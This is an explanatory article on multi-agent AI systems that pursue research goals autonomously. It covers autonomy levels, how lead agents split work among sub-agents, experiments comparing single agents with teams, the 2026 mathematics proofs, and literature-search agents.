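# Multi-agent AI systems that research a goal and publish the results on their own

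## What an autonomous research system is

An autonomous research system is a group of AI programs that takes a broad goal from a person, such as finding a treatment for a disease, and pursues it without further prompting. The programs split the goal into tasks, carry them out, combine the findings and publish a report or scientific paper. The first such systems to run on language models appeared in 2024. By 2026, companies and universities had built dozens, mostly for biology, chemistry and AI research. Many are called "AI scientists".

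Suppose a person types "find a treatment for this disease" into one of these systems and leaves. A language model on its own would answer with a few paragraphs and stop. To do more, it needs a *harness*, a program that runs the model, records what it does and gives it tools, such as a web search, a folder of files and a way to run code. The model writes a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out and adds the result to the model's input, and the model chooses its next step. A language model running in such a loop is an *agent*. *How we built our multi-agent research system*, an engineering post from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, defines agents in nearly the same way, as "LLMs [large language models] autonomously using tools in a loop".

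Usage of "harness" is less settled. Anthropic treats "scaffold" as another word for it, but Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* defines the scaffold as the instructions and tool descriptions that the model reads, and the harness as the loop that calls the model and determines when to stop.

The *lead agent* receives the sentence about the disease and writes a plan, which might cover how the disease damages cells, which drugs have already failed, and which approved drugs act on the same proteins. It then starts a *sub-agent* for each question and gives each one its own instruction.

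One reason to use several agents is that a model can take into account only a limited amount of text at once, called its *context window*. The window is measured in *tokens*, pieces of text roughly three quarters of an English word long. In the system Anthropic described, the window held 200,000 tokens, or about 150,000 words, the length of some twenty-five scientific papers of 6,000 words each. The harness cut off any text past that limit, so the lead agent first saved its plan to a separate memory. Each sub-agent reads in its own window and sends back only a summary of what it found. The lead agent reads the summaries, starts more sub-agents if it sees gaps, and writes the report. In Anthropic's system, a final agent then matches the claims in the report to their sources and adds the citations.

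A system counts as fully autonomous only if it does four parts of that run without a person: planning, delegation, synthesis and release. Planning means writing the list of tasks. Delegation means starting the other agents and writing their instructions. Synthesis means combining what those agents send back, including findings that contradict each other. Release means delivering the finished text unchanged to a reader, whether that reader is the person who asked, a conference's reviewers or anyone online.

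Most systems called AI scientists would not meet the requirement to publish their results on their own. Scripps AI Enablement's *The autonomous AI scientist landscape*, a catalogue of 65 systems, includes any system that takes real initiative in proposing hypotheses, designing experiments or analysing data. Only ten of the 65 entries list writing among the stages the system covers. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), uses a similarly broad definition. It counts any system that chooses the next action without a human in at least one stage of research, so a program that only reviews other people's papers qualifies.

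*AI-Research Agents in the Wild* (Komissarov and Ustyuzhanin, 2026) lists 139 public code repositories and 101 papers, found by 10 June 2026, under the umbrella term "autoresearch". The repositories include benchmarks, software libraries and curated lists, and 38 of the 139 neither compare candidate results nor have any mechanism for accepting or rejecting them. Counts this broad are therefore a poor guide to how many "AI scientists" can carry a project from goal to paper.

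### The scale of autonomy

An assistant is at the low end of the scale. The person decides every step, and the model searches, writes code or drafts text on request. A system further up completes a whole stage, such as the literature search, and then stops at an *approval point*, where work waits until a person agrees to go on. The top of the scale is the *unattended run*, in which the person sets the goal and the resources and does not approve or correct anything until the run ends. The disease example is an unattended run. It would have an approval point if, say, a person had to approve the lead agent's plan before it started any sub-agents.

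The same software can often run at more than one of these settings. *The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) presents a system in which a controlling program manages parallel research agents and checks each stage against a rubric. Ha used a development version alongside people to produce a conference paper, then ran the system on open problems in machine learning with no human involvement. Whether a system is autonomous therefore depends at least as much on how someone runs it as on the software.

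Ding and colleagues instead grade systems by how much of the research process they link together. L0 models only assist, and L1 models can search and code while a human directs them. An L2 system completes one bounded stage alone, an L3 system links several stages from idea to report, and an L4 system uses its results to choose the next step. L5, open-ended research, is an aspiration, and they place no system at that level.

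Human involvement does not reliably fall as the autonomy level rises. CAMEO, a materials-discovery platform from 2020 that reaches L4, involves a person at every step, while Proactive Reviewer, which only reviews papers and stands at L2, needs nobody once it has started. The grades are also rough. A second coder regraded ten of the systems from their abstracts alone and agreed with the first coder on the autonomy level for only half of them.

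Some of the most heavily used agents fall between the named positions. *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI's September report on its own laboratory, announced an "automated research intern", a system that works under human direction and can complete clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take an experienced researcher several days. Researchers there don't approve each stage, but over six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours involved at least one intervention. People also still choose the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have a fuller "automated AI researcher" by March 2028 and says it intends that system to work under human supervision too.

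### Three products and what people bring to them

An autonomous run can produce a cited literature report, a ranked list of hypotheses, or a complete paper with experiments. All three are called "research", which causes much confusion about what these systems can do without human help.

A literature report answers a question from documents that already exist. Anthropic's Research feature makes such reports from the web and from a user's own files. For the disease, the report would describe what other people have tried and learned. The person supplies the question, access to any private documents, and money. The cost can be significant, since Anthropic found that multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The run needs no laboratory and produces no new measurements.

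A ranked list of hypotheses goes beyond the documents. It might name twenty drugs worth testing against the disease, with the most promising first. Google's Co-Scientist and Robin, from the research organisation FutureHouse, both aim to produce such lists. The person names the disease at the start and provides the laboratory afterwards. The laboratory matters because, as Ding and colleagues explain, a hypothesis is a claim about something nobody yet knows, so no one can check whether it is correct when it is proposed. A model or a human panel can only rate it for novelty and plausibility. The hypotheses remain guesses until somebody runs a *wet-lab test*, a physical experiment on molecules, cells or animals.

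A complete paper reports experiments that the system designed and ran. Of the ten writing systems in the catalogue from Scripps AI Enablement, half belong to machine learning and scientific computing. This makes sense because experiments in those fields are computations, which an agent can start without anyone doing lab work. The person supplies a topic, pays for the computing time, and often provides more. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) describes two modes of The AI Scientist, the best-known paper generator. One mode starts from code templates that people wrote for a specific topic, while the other has no template and searches more widely. Jr. AI Scientist, from the University of Tokyo, starts from an existing paper and tries to improve on it.

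Some systems fall between these products. Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, and OpenScientist, an open-source system from Washington University in St. Louis and partner institutions, analyse data and write up what they find. The analysis can be new even though the system took no measurements itself. Roberts, Abrams and colleagues (2026) write in *An open agentic AI co-scientist for clinical and biomedical discovery* that OpenScientist investigates questions a scientist defines. In such runs, people contribute the question and, quite often, data that took years to collect.

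Nearly all autonomous research systems take some human input. Of the 24 runnable systems that Ding and colleagues examined in detail, 21 have at least one point where a person contributes, such as by supplying a topic, a template or a baseline to beat, or by approving each step. Specialists don't expect this to change soon. In *Autonomous scientific discovery*, a review published on 4 December, Guo, Di and colleagues (2026) expect AI to do the large-scale exploration and execution while people frame the problems, exercise critical judgment and remain accountable for the results.

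### From Adam to the swarms

The ambition to automate research is older than language models. In April 2009 the University of Cambridge (2009) announced Adam, a "robot scientist" that Ross King's team at Aberystwyth University had built with Cambridge colleagues. Adam looked for the unidentified genes that code for certain known enzymes in baker's yeast. Enzymes are the proteins that drive the yeast's chemical reactions. Adam proposed candidate genes, devised experiments to test each proposal, ran the experiments with laboratory robotics, interpreted the results and repeated the cycle.

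Humans still did much of the work. Researchers built the logical model of yeast metabolism that Adam used as background knowledge, and they designed the basic format of the experiments, including the growth conditions. They then confirmed the conclusions by hand. Adam had an unusually complete trail of evidence, which many later systems lack. *The Automation of Science* (2009), the paper on Adam in the journal *Science*, describes a formal record of more than 10,000 units of research, arranged in a tree ten levels deep, that links 6.6 million measurements of yeast growth to their logical description. A successor, Eve, applied the approach to drug discovery.

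With language models, researchers no longer had to build a logical model by hand for each new field. In 2024 the Japanese company Sakana AI released The AI Scientist, which took a topic and a code template, then generated ideas, ran experiments, analyzed the results, wrote a manuscript and reviewed it. A second version in 2025 depended less on templates. But these more general systems lacked the built-in checking that Adam's narrow domain had allowed, and Ding and colleagues see that loss as the field's central problem.

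During 2025, AI companies turned multi-agent search into everyday products, such as Anthropic's Research feature. Other groups built systems to study disease and analyze laboratory data, including Co-Scientist, Robin and, in November, Kosmos. The teams of agents were small by later standards. In Anthropic's product, the lead agent typically started three to five sub-agents at a time, though its instructions allowed more than ten for complex questions.

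In 2026 some groups moved from using a handful of agents to using a *swarm*, a large group of agents working on one goal or field, often with little fixed structure. *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) reported that Anthropic's researchers had prompted about 950 agents to search a large DNA database. *No. 032* (Torres, 2026), a November newsletter on AI in science, summarised a preprint in which thousands of agents worked in parallel on one atlas of gene activity in the brain, each on its own part.

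A large system can still depend on people. Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that its scientists gave the DNA search "only high-level direction", so the search may have been close to unattended. But people were involved in the wider research programme. The same announcement describes the group's broader method as one in which agents and humans collaborate at every step, and Anthropic built its own laboratory to test what the agents propose.

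Smaller teams also moved towards full papers. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues set a system from Google Cloud AI Research to work on 107 problems from recent AI publications, to produce papers and code. The line of research behind Adam also continues. In *Agentic AI integrated with scientific knowledge*, Brunnsåker, Gower, King and colleagues (2026) combine language-model agents with laboratory validation in biology.

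The table below compares the main systems as of December 2026. The last column gives the minimum a person has to do, though people often do more.

| System | Maker | Input | Output | Where a human is needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Anthropic | A question | Cited literature report | Asking the question; giving access to private files |
| Co-Scientist | Google | A biomedical research goal | Ranked hypotheses and proposed experiments | Setting the goal; running wet-lab tests |
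| Robin | FutureHouse | A disease | Drug candidates; analysis of the test results | Naming the disease; running wet-lab tests |
| Kosmos | Edison Scientific | A goal and a dataset | Written report on new analyses | Supplying the data |
| OpenScientist | Washington University in St. Louis and partners | A scientist's question | Analyses and a report | Defining the question |
| Claude agent swarm | Anthropic | High-level direction and DNA data | Candidate enzyme systems | Directing the search; laboratory work |
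| The AI Scientist | Sakana AI | A topic, with or without a code template | Machine-learning paper with experiments | Choosing the topic; writing the template in one mode |
| The Agentic Scientist | Ha | An open computational problem | Experiments and a report | Choosing the problem; optional help at later stages |
| ScientistTwo | Google Cloud AI Research | A research problem in AI | Paper and code | Choosing the problem |

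## Splitting a goal into tasks for sub-agents

Before any research starts, the lead agent decides how to divide the goal. A good division lets several agents work at once without repeating each other and produces findings that fit together. Anthropic's Research feature from 2025 is a well-documented example.

### How Anthropic's system divides a question

The lead agent first judges how hard the question is. Early versions sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple query, so Anthropic added rules to the instructions for matching effort to difficulty. A simple factual question gets one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls. A direct comparison might get 2 to 4 sub-agents with 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research can get more than 10 sub-agents.

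The lead agent gives each sub-agent a *brief*, an instruction consisting of an objective, a format for the answer, guidance on tools and sources, and the boundaries of the task. The boundaries matter because sub-agents cannot coordinate with each other while they work.

The sub-agents then search in parallel. They are instructed to start with short, broad queries and narrow down once they see what exists. Without that instruction, they tended to write long, specific queries that returned little. After each result, a sub-agent judges its quality, looks for gaps and revises the next query. Each sub-agent uses three or more tools at once. Running sub-agents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions.

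The lead agent waits for all the summaries in a batch before it continues, so one slow search can delay the run. While it waits, it can't redirect a sub-agent that has strayed from its task. The agent that adds the citations works last, so the system may not detect an unsupported claim until the sub-agent that produced it has finished.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a team with Claude Opus 4 as the lead agent and Claude Sonnet 4 sub-agents scored 90.2% higher than Claude Opus 4 working alone. This is a relative gain; for example, a rise from 40 points to about 76 would be a 90.2% gain. One task was to find all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500 share index. The team found them by dividing up the work, while the single agent searched step by step and failed.

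Anthropic's engineers can use an internal test to check whether one version of their product beats another on the questions they care about. The result is weaker evidence for anyone else, because the company wrote the test, built both systems and published neither the questions nor the underlying scores. Anthropic says the multi-agent system did especially well on questions with many independent parts, so the gain might be much smaller on other kinds of research.

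The team probably also used far more tokens. In Anthropic's data, a single agent uses about 4 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and a team uses about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. Anthropic thinks teams work mainly because they use enough tokens. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model brought the total to 95%. These are correlations, so they don't show that any given agent would improve by using more tokens. Upgrading to Claude Sonnet 4 gave a larger improvement than doubling the tokens available to Claude Sonnet 3.7.

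### A task tree for disease X

The following invented example applies Anthropic's rules for briefs and effort to the goal "find a treatment for disease X".

An agent with only a computer cannot show that a treatment works in patients. The lead agent therefore starts by writing down what the run can deliver: a ranked list of up to five approved drugs that might help, with the evidence for and against each one and a proposed wet-lab test. It keeps the original goal next to this narrower version so the final report can explain the difference.

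The run has a budget of one million tokens, counting each token the agents read or write only once. A real bill would be higher because the harness resends an agent's earlier text to the model at each step. If a typical search result is 5,000 tokens, a sub-agent with 120,000 tokens can make 20 searches and have 20,000 tokens left for reasoning and writing.

| Task | Waits for | Question in the brief | Stops when | Tokens |
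|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan (lead agent) | Nothing | What can this run deliver, and which tasks does it need? | Tasks A to C have briefs | 30,000 |
| A. Mechanism | Plan | Which proteins drive the disease, and how strong is the evidence? | It has three well-supported proteins, or after 20 searches | 120,000 |
| B. Past trials | Plan | Which drugs have people already tested, and what happened? | Five searches in a row find no new drug, or after 20 searches | 120,000 |
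| C. Patients' needs | Plan | What do patients take now, and what must a new drug be able to do? | It has a list of requirements, or after 10 searches | 60,000 |
| D1–D3. Drugs | A | Which approved drugs act on this protein? (one sub-agent per protein) | It has ten drugs, or after 15 searches | 270,000 |
| E. Safety | C, D1–D3 | Could patients with X take each drug at a useful dose? | Every drug has an answer, or after 16 searches | 100,000 |
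| F. The case against | B, D1–D3 | What is the best evidence that each drug would fail? | Every drug has an answer, or after 20 searches | 120,000 |
| Ranking and report (lead agent) | E, F | Which drugs survive, and in what order? | The report is complete | 60,000 |
| Citations | Report | Which passage supports each claim? | Every claim has a source or a warning | 40,000 |
| Reserve | – | One follow-up question | – | 80,000 |

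Task A might use ClinVar, a database of gene variants and their links to disease, and tasks D1 to D3 might use ChEMBL, which covers drug-like molecules and their biological targets. Anthropic's workbench, Claude Science, can search both, according to *Claude Science, an AI workbench for scientists, is now available* (2026). The company Manifold Bio has used it for a similar job. For each combination of tissue and target, Claude Science assessed whether the target was present on the cell surface, how it moved through the cell and whether it was safe to aim at, then ranked the candidates.

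A full brief for task B could read:

> List every drug that researchers have tested in people with disease X. Search trial registries first, then journal papers. Use press releases only to discover trials. For each drug, give the protein it acts on, the number of patients, the main result, the reason the trial ended and a link. Include trials that ended without publishing results. Another agent is looking for new candidates, so do not suggest any. Stop after 20 searches, or after five in a row that find no new drug. Return at most 1,500 words, and list anything you could not establish.

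The eight assignments take three rounds. Tasks A, B and C can run together, followed by D1 to D3, then E and F. More agents would not shorten the run much, because D cannot start without the names of the proteins, and agents cannot check a drug's safety until they have found the drug in D.

A mistake in task A would do the most damage. If its agent picks the wrong protein, the D agents will do careful work on drugs that had no chance of working. The lead agent could reasonably use the reserve to get a second opinion on A before it starts D. If A finds no convincing protein, the lead agent should drop D and ask which drugs relieve the symptoms, instead of giving three sub-agents a weak guess each.

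The whole run needs a stopping rule too. It could end when E and F are complete or when the agents have used 900,000 tokens, which leaves enough for the ranking and the citations. The lead agent must be allowed to report that no drug survived, or it may keep starting new searches until one passes.

Larger projects need a more formal record of which tasks depend on which. When Anthropic used Claude to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem (write the proof in a form that a computer can check), a tool called Prove2Me kept a graph of the theorem statements. The agents used the graph to decide which proof to attempt next. This let several of them work in parallel and reduced the harm when an agent lost track of earlier work.

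### Four ways to organise the work

In a *fixed pipeline*, programmers set the order of the steps before the run begins. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes one that turns a one-sentence instruction into a report. An agent picks an open problem and writes a program that scores solutions. The harness tests this program on cases with known answers, and another agent tries to fool it. The system then searches for solutions, an agent that never sees the scoring program checks the results, and the system produces the report. Each agent works in a fresh environment. Three runs cost between $7.59 and $9.97 each.

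A pipeline guarantees that every run goes through the same checks, and its cost is fairly easy to predict, but it adapts poorly to unexpected results. For example, a pipeline for disease X with a step called "find drugs for the protein" would carry out that step even if the previous one had not found a convincing protein. Pipelines do scale well. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Agent Collaboration for Automated Research* (Shen, Yi and colleagues, 2026) cites the Fully Automated Research System, which has one agent each for ideas, planning, experiments and writing. It produced 166 papers in 417 hours for $186,000, or about $1,100 per paper.

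A *planning lead agent*, as in Anthropic's product, draws up a new tree of tasks for each goal and can revise it after each round. This suits questions where the useful steps only become clear during the research. But everything goes through one agent, so a mistake in its plan affects every sub-agent. Anthropic also found that small changes to the lead agent could change the sub-agents' behaviour unpredictably, which makes the arrangement hard to tune.

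*Self-organising teams* have no lead agent. In *AutoScientists*, Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026) built such a system for computational experiments, usually with nine agents. It starts without teams or a list of directions. All the agents read the task, the best model so far and a shared forum, then propose directions and criticise each other's proposals. The last agent in the discussion writes a list of teams, each with its own direction.

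Inside a team, "analyst" agents add proposals to a queue, and "experiment" agents take them from the queue and run them. Every result, including failures, goes into a shared record, and each team keeps a register of dead ends. If an improvement is small enough to be noise, an agent repeats the experiment with a different random seed before accepting it. After roughly ten experiments without progress, the agents return to discussion and may merge, split or replace the teams.

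Gao and colleagues compared AutoScientists with Autoresearch, in which a single agent repeatedly edits code and keeps the changes that help. Both used the same model and the same computing power for experiments. On 24 biomedical machine-learning tasks, AutoScientists beat an average of 74.4% of the human entries on public leaderboards, against 66.1% for Autoresearch. The standard errors were 6.2 and 7.4 points, so chance could explain some of that gap. On a task about training a small language model, AutoScientists needed 34 experiments to get as far as Autoresearch got in 65. Starting from a model that AutoScientists had already improved, AutoScientists found seven more improvements, while Autoresearch found none in 100 experiments.

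The comparison matched experiments and hardware, but nine agents that debate every proposal may well use more tokens than one agent working alone. The extra discussion makes sense when an experiment costs much more than the discussion does, as is usually the case in drug research.

The physics paper *Agentic Swarms Discover Enhanchment of Fractional Chern Insulator Gaps* (2026) has a good design for testing how much of the benefit comes from communication. In it, 18 agents share a message board and choose their own roles, such as explorer or verifier. They are told to consider an unexplored direction if most of the others are converging on one idea. The control agents get the same instructions without the parts about communication.

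The last option is a *bare instruction*, which gives an agent a goal and some permissions but no workflow. The Purdue University swarm experiment in *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), for instance, let the agent decide how many sub-agents to use, from none to 15 at a time. The agent can organise the work to suit the problem, but nobody knows in advance how much it will spend or when it will finish.

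Scientific American reported that, after a successful proof, OpenAI released a prompt with instructions for the model to delegate to as many as 64 agents in parallel. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, said most of the prompt was there to get the model to put in enough effort.

### One agent or several, on equal budgets

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They ran nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks, with the same tools and prompts throughout. Each model worked alone and in four kinds of team. In *independent* teams, the agents never communicate, and a program joins their answers. *Centralised* teams have a lead agent, *decentralised* teams debate among themselves, and *hybrid* teams have a lead agent and also debate.

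| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office work | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
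| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

The percentages for teams are changes relative to the single agent. Across all results, teams did 0.3% worse on average, but this average isn't very informative because the results vary so much.

The financial tasks were easy to split. One agent could read company filings while another followed the news and a third looked at operations, and a lead agent combined what they found. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depended on the one before. To craft a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and a third to do the crafting. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and messages between the agents used up tokens the team needed for thinking.

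Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents tends to hurt once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. Their own results fit this rule only loosely. Decentralised teams did better than a single agent on office work, where the single agent already succeeded 63% of the time, and teams with a lead agent did worse on command-line tasks, where the single agent succeeded only 34% of the time. Whether the task divides naturally seems to matter more. They also report that independent teams amplified errors 17-fold and centralised teams only about 4-fold, but those figures are estimates of extra work based on the tokens in the logs. The teams' failure rate was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

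The budgets were also less equal than they sound. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) points out that Kim and colleagues matched the maximum number of steps and the average number of reasoning tokens, but did not describe a hard limit on tokens in each attempt. Single agents averaged 7.2 turns and centralised teams 27.7. Any advantage probably went to the teams, which makes their poor results on sequential tasks more convincing and their gain in finance somewhat less so.

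Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more tightly by giving each system the same maximum number of "thinking" tokens, the text a model writes to itself before answering. They compared a single agent with five team designs on questions that require several facts in sequence. With a limit of 1,000 tokens, the single agent answered 41.8% of questions correctly on average, and the best team design, a debate, answered 38.8%. At 10,000 tokens, the scores were almost equal, at 42.6% and 42.3%. Teams clearly did better only at 100 tokens, where the models could hardly reason.

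Tran and Kiela also give a mathematical reason to expect this. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* everything that a single agent can see, and *M* the messages that a team writes on the basis of *C*. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, says that

*I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)*

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. A summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the text it summarises. So an ideal single agent can always do at least as well as the team, since it could write the same messages to itself and then answer from those.

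Real models do not use all the text in their input equally well, so a team of agents can sometimes do better than a single agent. Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the text. When they replaced 70% of it with random words, a team that worked in steps did clearly better than the single agent. When they added irrelevant sentences on the same topic, which is closer to what a web search returns, the single agent still did better.

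The argument applies less to research than to answering questions. It depends on all the text being available at the start and fitting in one agent's context window. The eight sub-agents in the disease example would read and write up to 790,000 tokens between them, almost four times the window that Anthropic described. A single agent would have to discard or summarise most of that along the way, so it would lose information too. Tran and Kiela did not test agents with tools.

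Shen and colleagues tested agents on a research task, improving the code that trains a small language model. A single agent made some progress and then got stuck. Three sub-agents working separately, with a coordinator that tried to merge their best changes, improved faster early on. A team of three specialist agents that edited the same code in turn crashed more often, but did better at deep changes to the model when each training job could run for longer. Each training job had the same budget and each system had the same number of rounds, but the sub-agents could run up to four jobs per round while the single agent ran one, so their fast start may come from having more attempts.

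Overall, the experiments suggest that splitting helps when the parts are independent and there is more to read than one agent can handle. It hurts when each step depends on the last, when all the agents need the same context, or when the task is so small that writing the briefs takes longer than doing the work. Anthropic gives similar advice, and in 2025 it considered most programming a poor fit for teams of agents.

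### The mathematics runs of 2026

All of those experiments used models well behind the best of late 2026. The most impressive recent examples of agents working together come from mathematics, but none included a comparison with one agent on the same budget.

In August 2026, Anthropic described what happened when Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, told an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis. This 1859 conjecture concerns the zeta function, which describes how the prime numbers are distributed. The conjecture is that all the zeros of the function that matter for the primes lie on a single line.

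Claude tried 650 ideas and none worked, so Sumner asked it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 sub-agents, which ran 2,400 commands, made thousands of numerical checks against known zeros and reviewed each other's work. The two sessions used 31 million output tokens. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie on the line, up from the previous record of 41.6%. It then had sub-agents look for counterexamples, prove the result again from scratch and search 54 papers to see whether anyone had found it before.

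Sumner left the mathematical choices to Claude, so this is close to a true one-line goal. He did send messages of encouragement, mostly variations on "keep going", and Anthropic thinks these helped Claude get past its initial doubts. It's hard to say whether the second attempt succeeded because of the sub-agents, since it also went much deeper and came after 650 failures.

OpenAI's run in September was much larger, and people directed it more. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the speeds in a smooth flow could grow without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that they can. The group that found it had about 10,000 agents working at once and reached the proof about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on this problem took about 130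 billion output tokens, roughly 4,000 times as many as Anthropic's run on the zeta function, and the agents sent each other 2.7 million messages. OpenAI's executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

The OpenAI researchers did much of the top-level splitting themselves. They divided the agents into groups and gave some groups the versions of the Navier–Stokes problem that call for a proof of smoothness and others the versions that call for a disproof. They also assigned easier problems. Nearly 100 agents solved one of these, the same question for a fluid without viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers then moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them that solution to build on, and encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, OpenAI's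 coding agent, to collect the best ideas from each group and share them with the others.

The run shows that thousands of agents can work productively on one problem. But it was people who noticed that the easier problem had provided a way to approach the harder one and decided what the agents should work on next, so the run is not evidence that a lead agent could have organised them.

The November proof of the Riemann hypothesis was even further from an unattended run. Williams (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof with Claude and released it as 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. According to Alpöge's account, summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting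 to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Because the work was divided between a person and a model, it offers little guidance on how to divide work among agents.

### Systems that choose their own question

A person picked the problem in each of those runs. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026), the agent also picks the problem, and the person only describes a research area in a sentence or two.

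Those sentences seem to have strongly influenced what the agent studied. In the first of 13 development runs, the agent was given no area. It thought of two questions, chose an exact calculation in classical probability, and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours available. When the area was computer science, it mostly studied computer systems and AI tools. In one run, 7 of its 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage, caching or removing duplicate data, apparently because the instructions limited the storage it could use. Fujimura then removed the area and added a sentence that suggested societal problems and open data. Of the next 15 candidates, 14 were about societal problems, and the agent chose to study the monitoring of drinking water for PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals. Other parts of the instructions also changed between runs, and sometimes the model did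 too, so the runs suggest that the sentences caused these differences but don't prove it.

In the final version, the agent lists recent technologies, looks for fields outside computer science where they might remove an obstacle, and writes at least twelve questions. It revises or discards any question whose answer follows from definitions or can't be checked against public data. A different model criticises the best five, and the agent scores them and picks one. Five runs in a row each produced a finished paper without research advice from a person, and AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard of an academic workshop. The paper discloses that Fujimura meant the first of these runs as a pilot and decided to count it after seeing three of the later results.

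Ganesan's pipeline also chooses its own problem, but from a narrower range. By default, the agents must choose an open problem whose best known answer a program can check exactly. In the three autonomous runs, they chose two problems about codes and one about sorting networks, and matched the public record each time but never beat it. The system had earlier produced four new results in quantum information, but a person had selected the problem, written the scoring program and updated the notes after each session. The autonomous runs suggest, as Ganesan says, that this preparation was a large part of the earlier success, but three runs are too few to show that agents choose worse problems than people do.

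### What bad delegation looks like in the logs

A log of every brief and tool call makes most delegation mistakes easy to spot, especially vague briefs. Anthropic at first let its lead agent write instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One sub-agent studied the 2021 car chip shortage, while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The final report might have looked fine, but the log would show two agents running nearly the same searches and none covering the years in between.

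Some duplication is useful, because two agents that reach the same answer separately can catch each other's mistakes. Kim and colleagues found 41% to 50% overlap between agents in a team, based on how similar the agents' outputs were, which is only a rough guide to repeated work. They found that overlap helped slightly as teams grew. Duplication is a problem when nobody planned for it and the budget was set on the assumption that each agent would cover something new.

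Findings can also get lost between agents. Tran and Kiela looked at 124 questions that a single agent got right and a team got wrong. In 23 of them, the team wrote down the correct answer during its reasoning but left it out of its final answer. In the disease example, a sub-agent might note that a promising drug failed a trial, and the summary might then omit it.

Narrowing the goal is the hardest mistake to see, because each step looks reasonable. For example, a person asks for a treatment for disease X. The lead agent plans a review of approved drugs and writes "recent trials" in the brief for task B. The sub-agent reads papers from the past five years and finds no trials. The report then says that nobody has tested a drug for the disease, even though the run established only that one agent found no such trial in five years of papers. Anthropic's zeta run also answered a smaller question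 than Sumner had asked, but the announcement said so at the start.

The simplest check is to compare the original goal with the plan, the briefs and the report's main claim. This takes a careful reader, because a goal can also change when an agent turns it into a number. In one of Ganesan's autonomous runs, an agent wrote a score that ranked results in the wrong direction, and none of the pipeline's checks detected the error.

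## Searching the literature and combining what the agents find

Once the sub-agents have their briefs, most of them begin by finding papers and extracting what each one reports.

### From a query to a cited claim

*MagTrace* (Sun and Peng, 2026) describes each step of this work for a single agent. The agent takes the name of a material and reports its magnetic order, the pattern in which its atoms' magnetic moments line up. Papers often describe the same order in different ways, and later experiments sometimes overturn earlier findings.

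The agent begins with a query. A search tool sends it to four databases of papers, removes duplicates and returns ten results. The agent then rewrites the query and searches again, for up to 16 rounds and 80 papers. It can also look up each paper's journal and check whether the journal has retracted (formally withdrawn) the paper.

Next it reads up to 20 papers in full, if free copies exist. To save space in the context window, the reading tool passes on at most 8,000 characters about magnetism from each paper. *DeepXiv-SDK* (2026) describes another way to save space. Agents look at a short preview of each paper and open individual sections only when they need them.

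The agent then extracts the claims. For each magnetic order, it records the type, how the pattern repeats through the crystal, the measurement conditions and the supporting papers. The conditions matter because a measurement under high pressure doesn't contradict a different result at normal pressure.

Before resolving a conflict, the agent must check whether two papers really disagree. It uses a comparison tool to determine whether two descriptions refer to the same order. Without the tool, the agent might mistake a difference in notation for a disagreement, or miss that two groups had confirmed the same result. If two disputed orders can't both be right, the agent gets one more search and one more round of reading. It can still report both as contested. It also gives each order a confidence score, based mostly on whether independent research groups agree.

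Finally, a program checks the citations, a task that Anthropic's system leaves to a separate agent. If the answer cites a retracted paper or one that the agent never retrieved, the program sends the answer back to the model once for correction.

Sun and Peng tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 18 materials in three conditions. It scored 0.548 out of 1 when it answered from memory, 0.676 with the abstracts from one search, and 0.839 as the full agent. With the single search, it usually identified the right type of order, but in 85% of cases it left out how the pattern repeats, so those answers were not enough to start a calculation.

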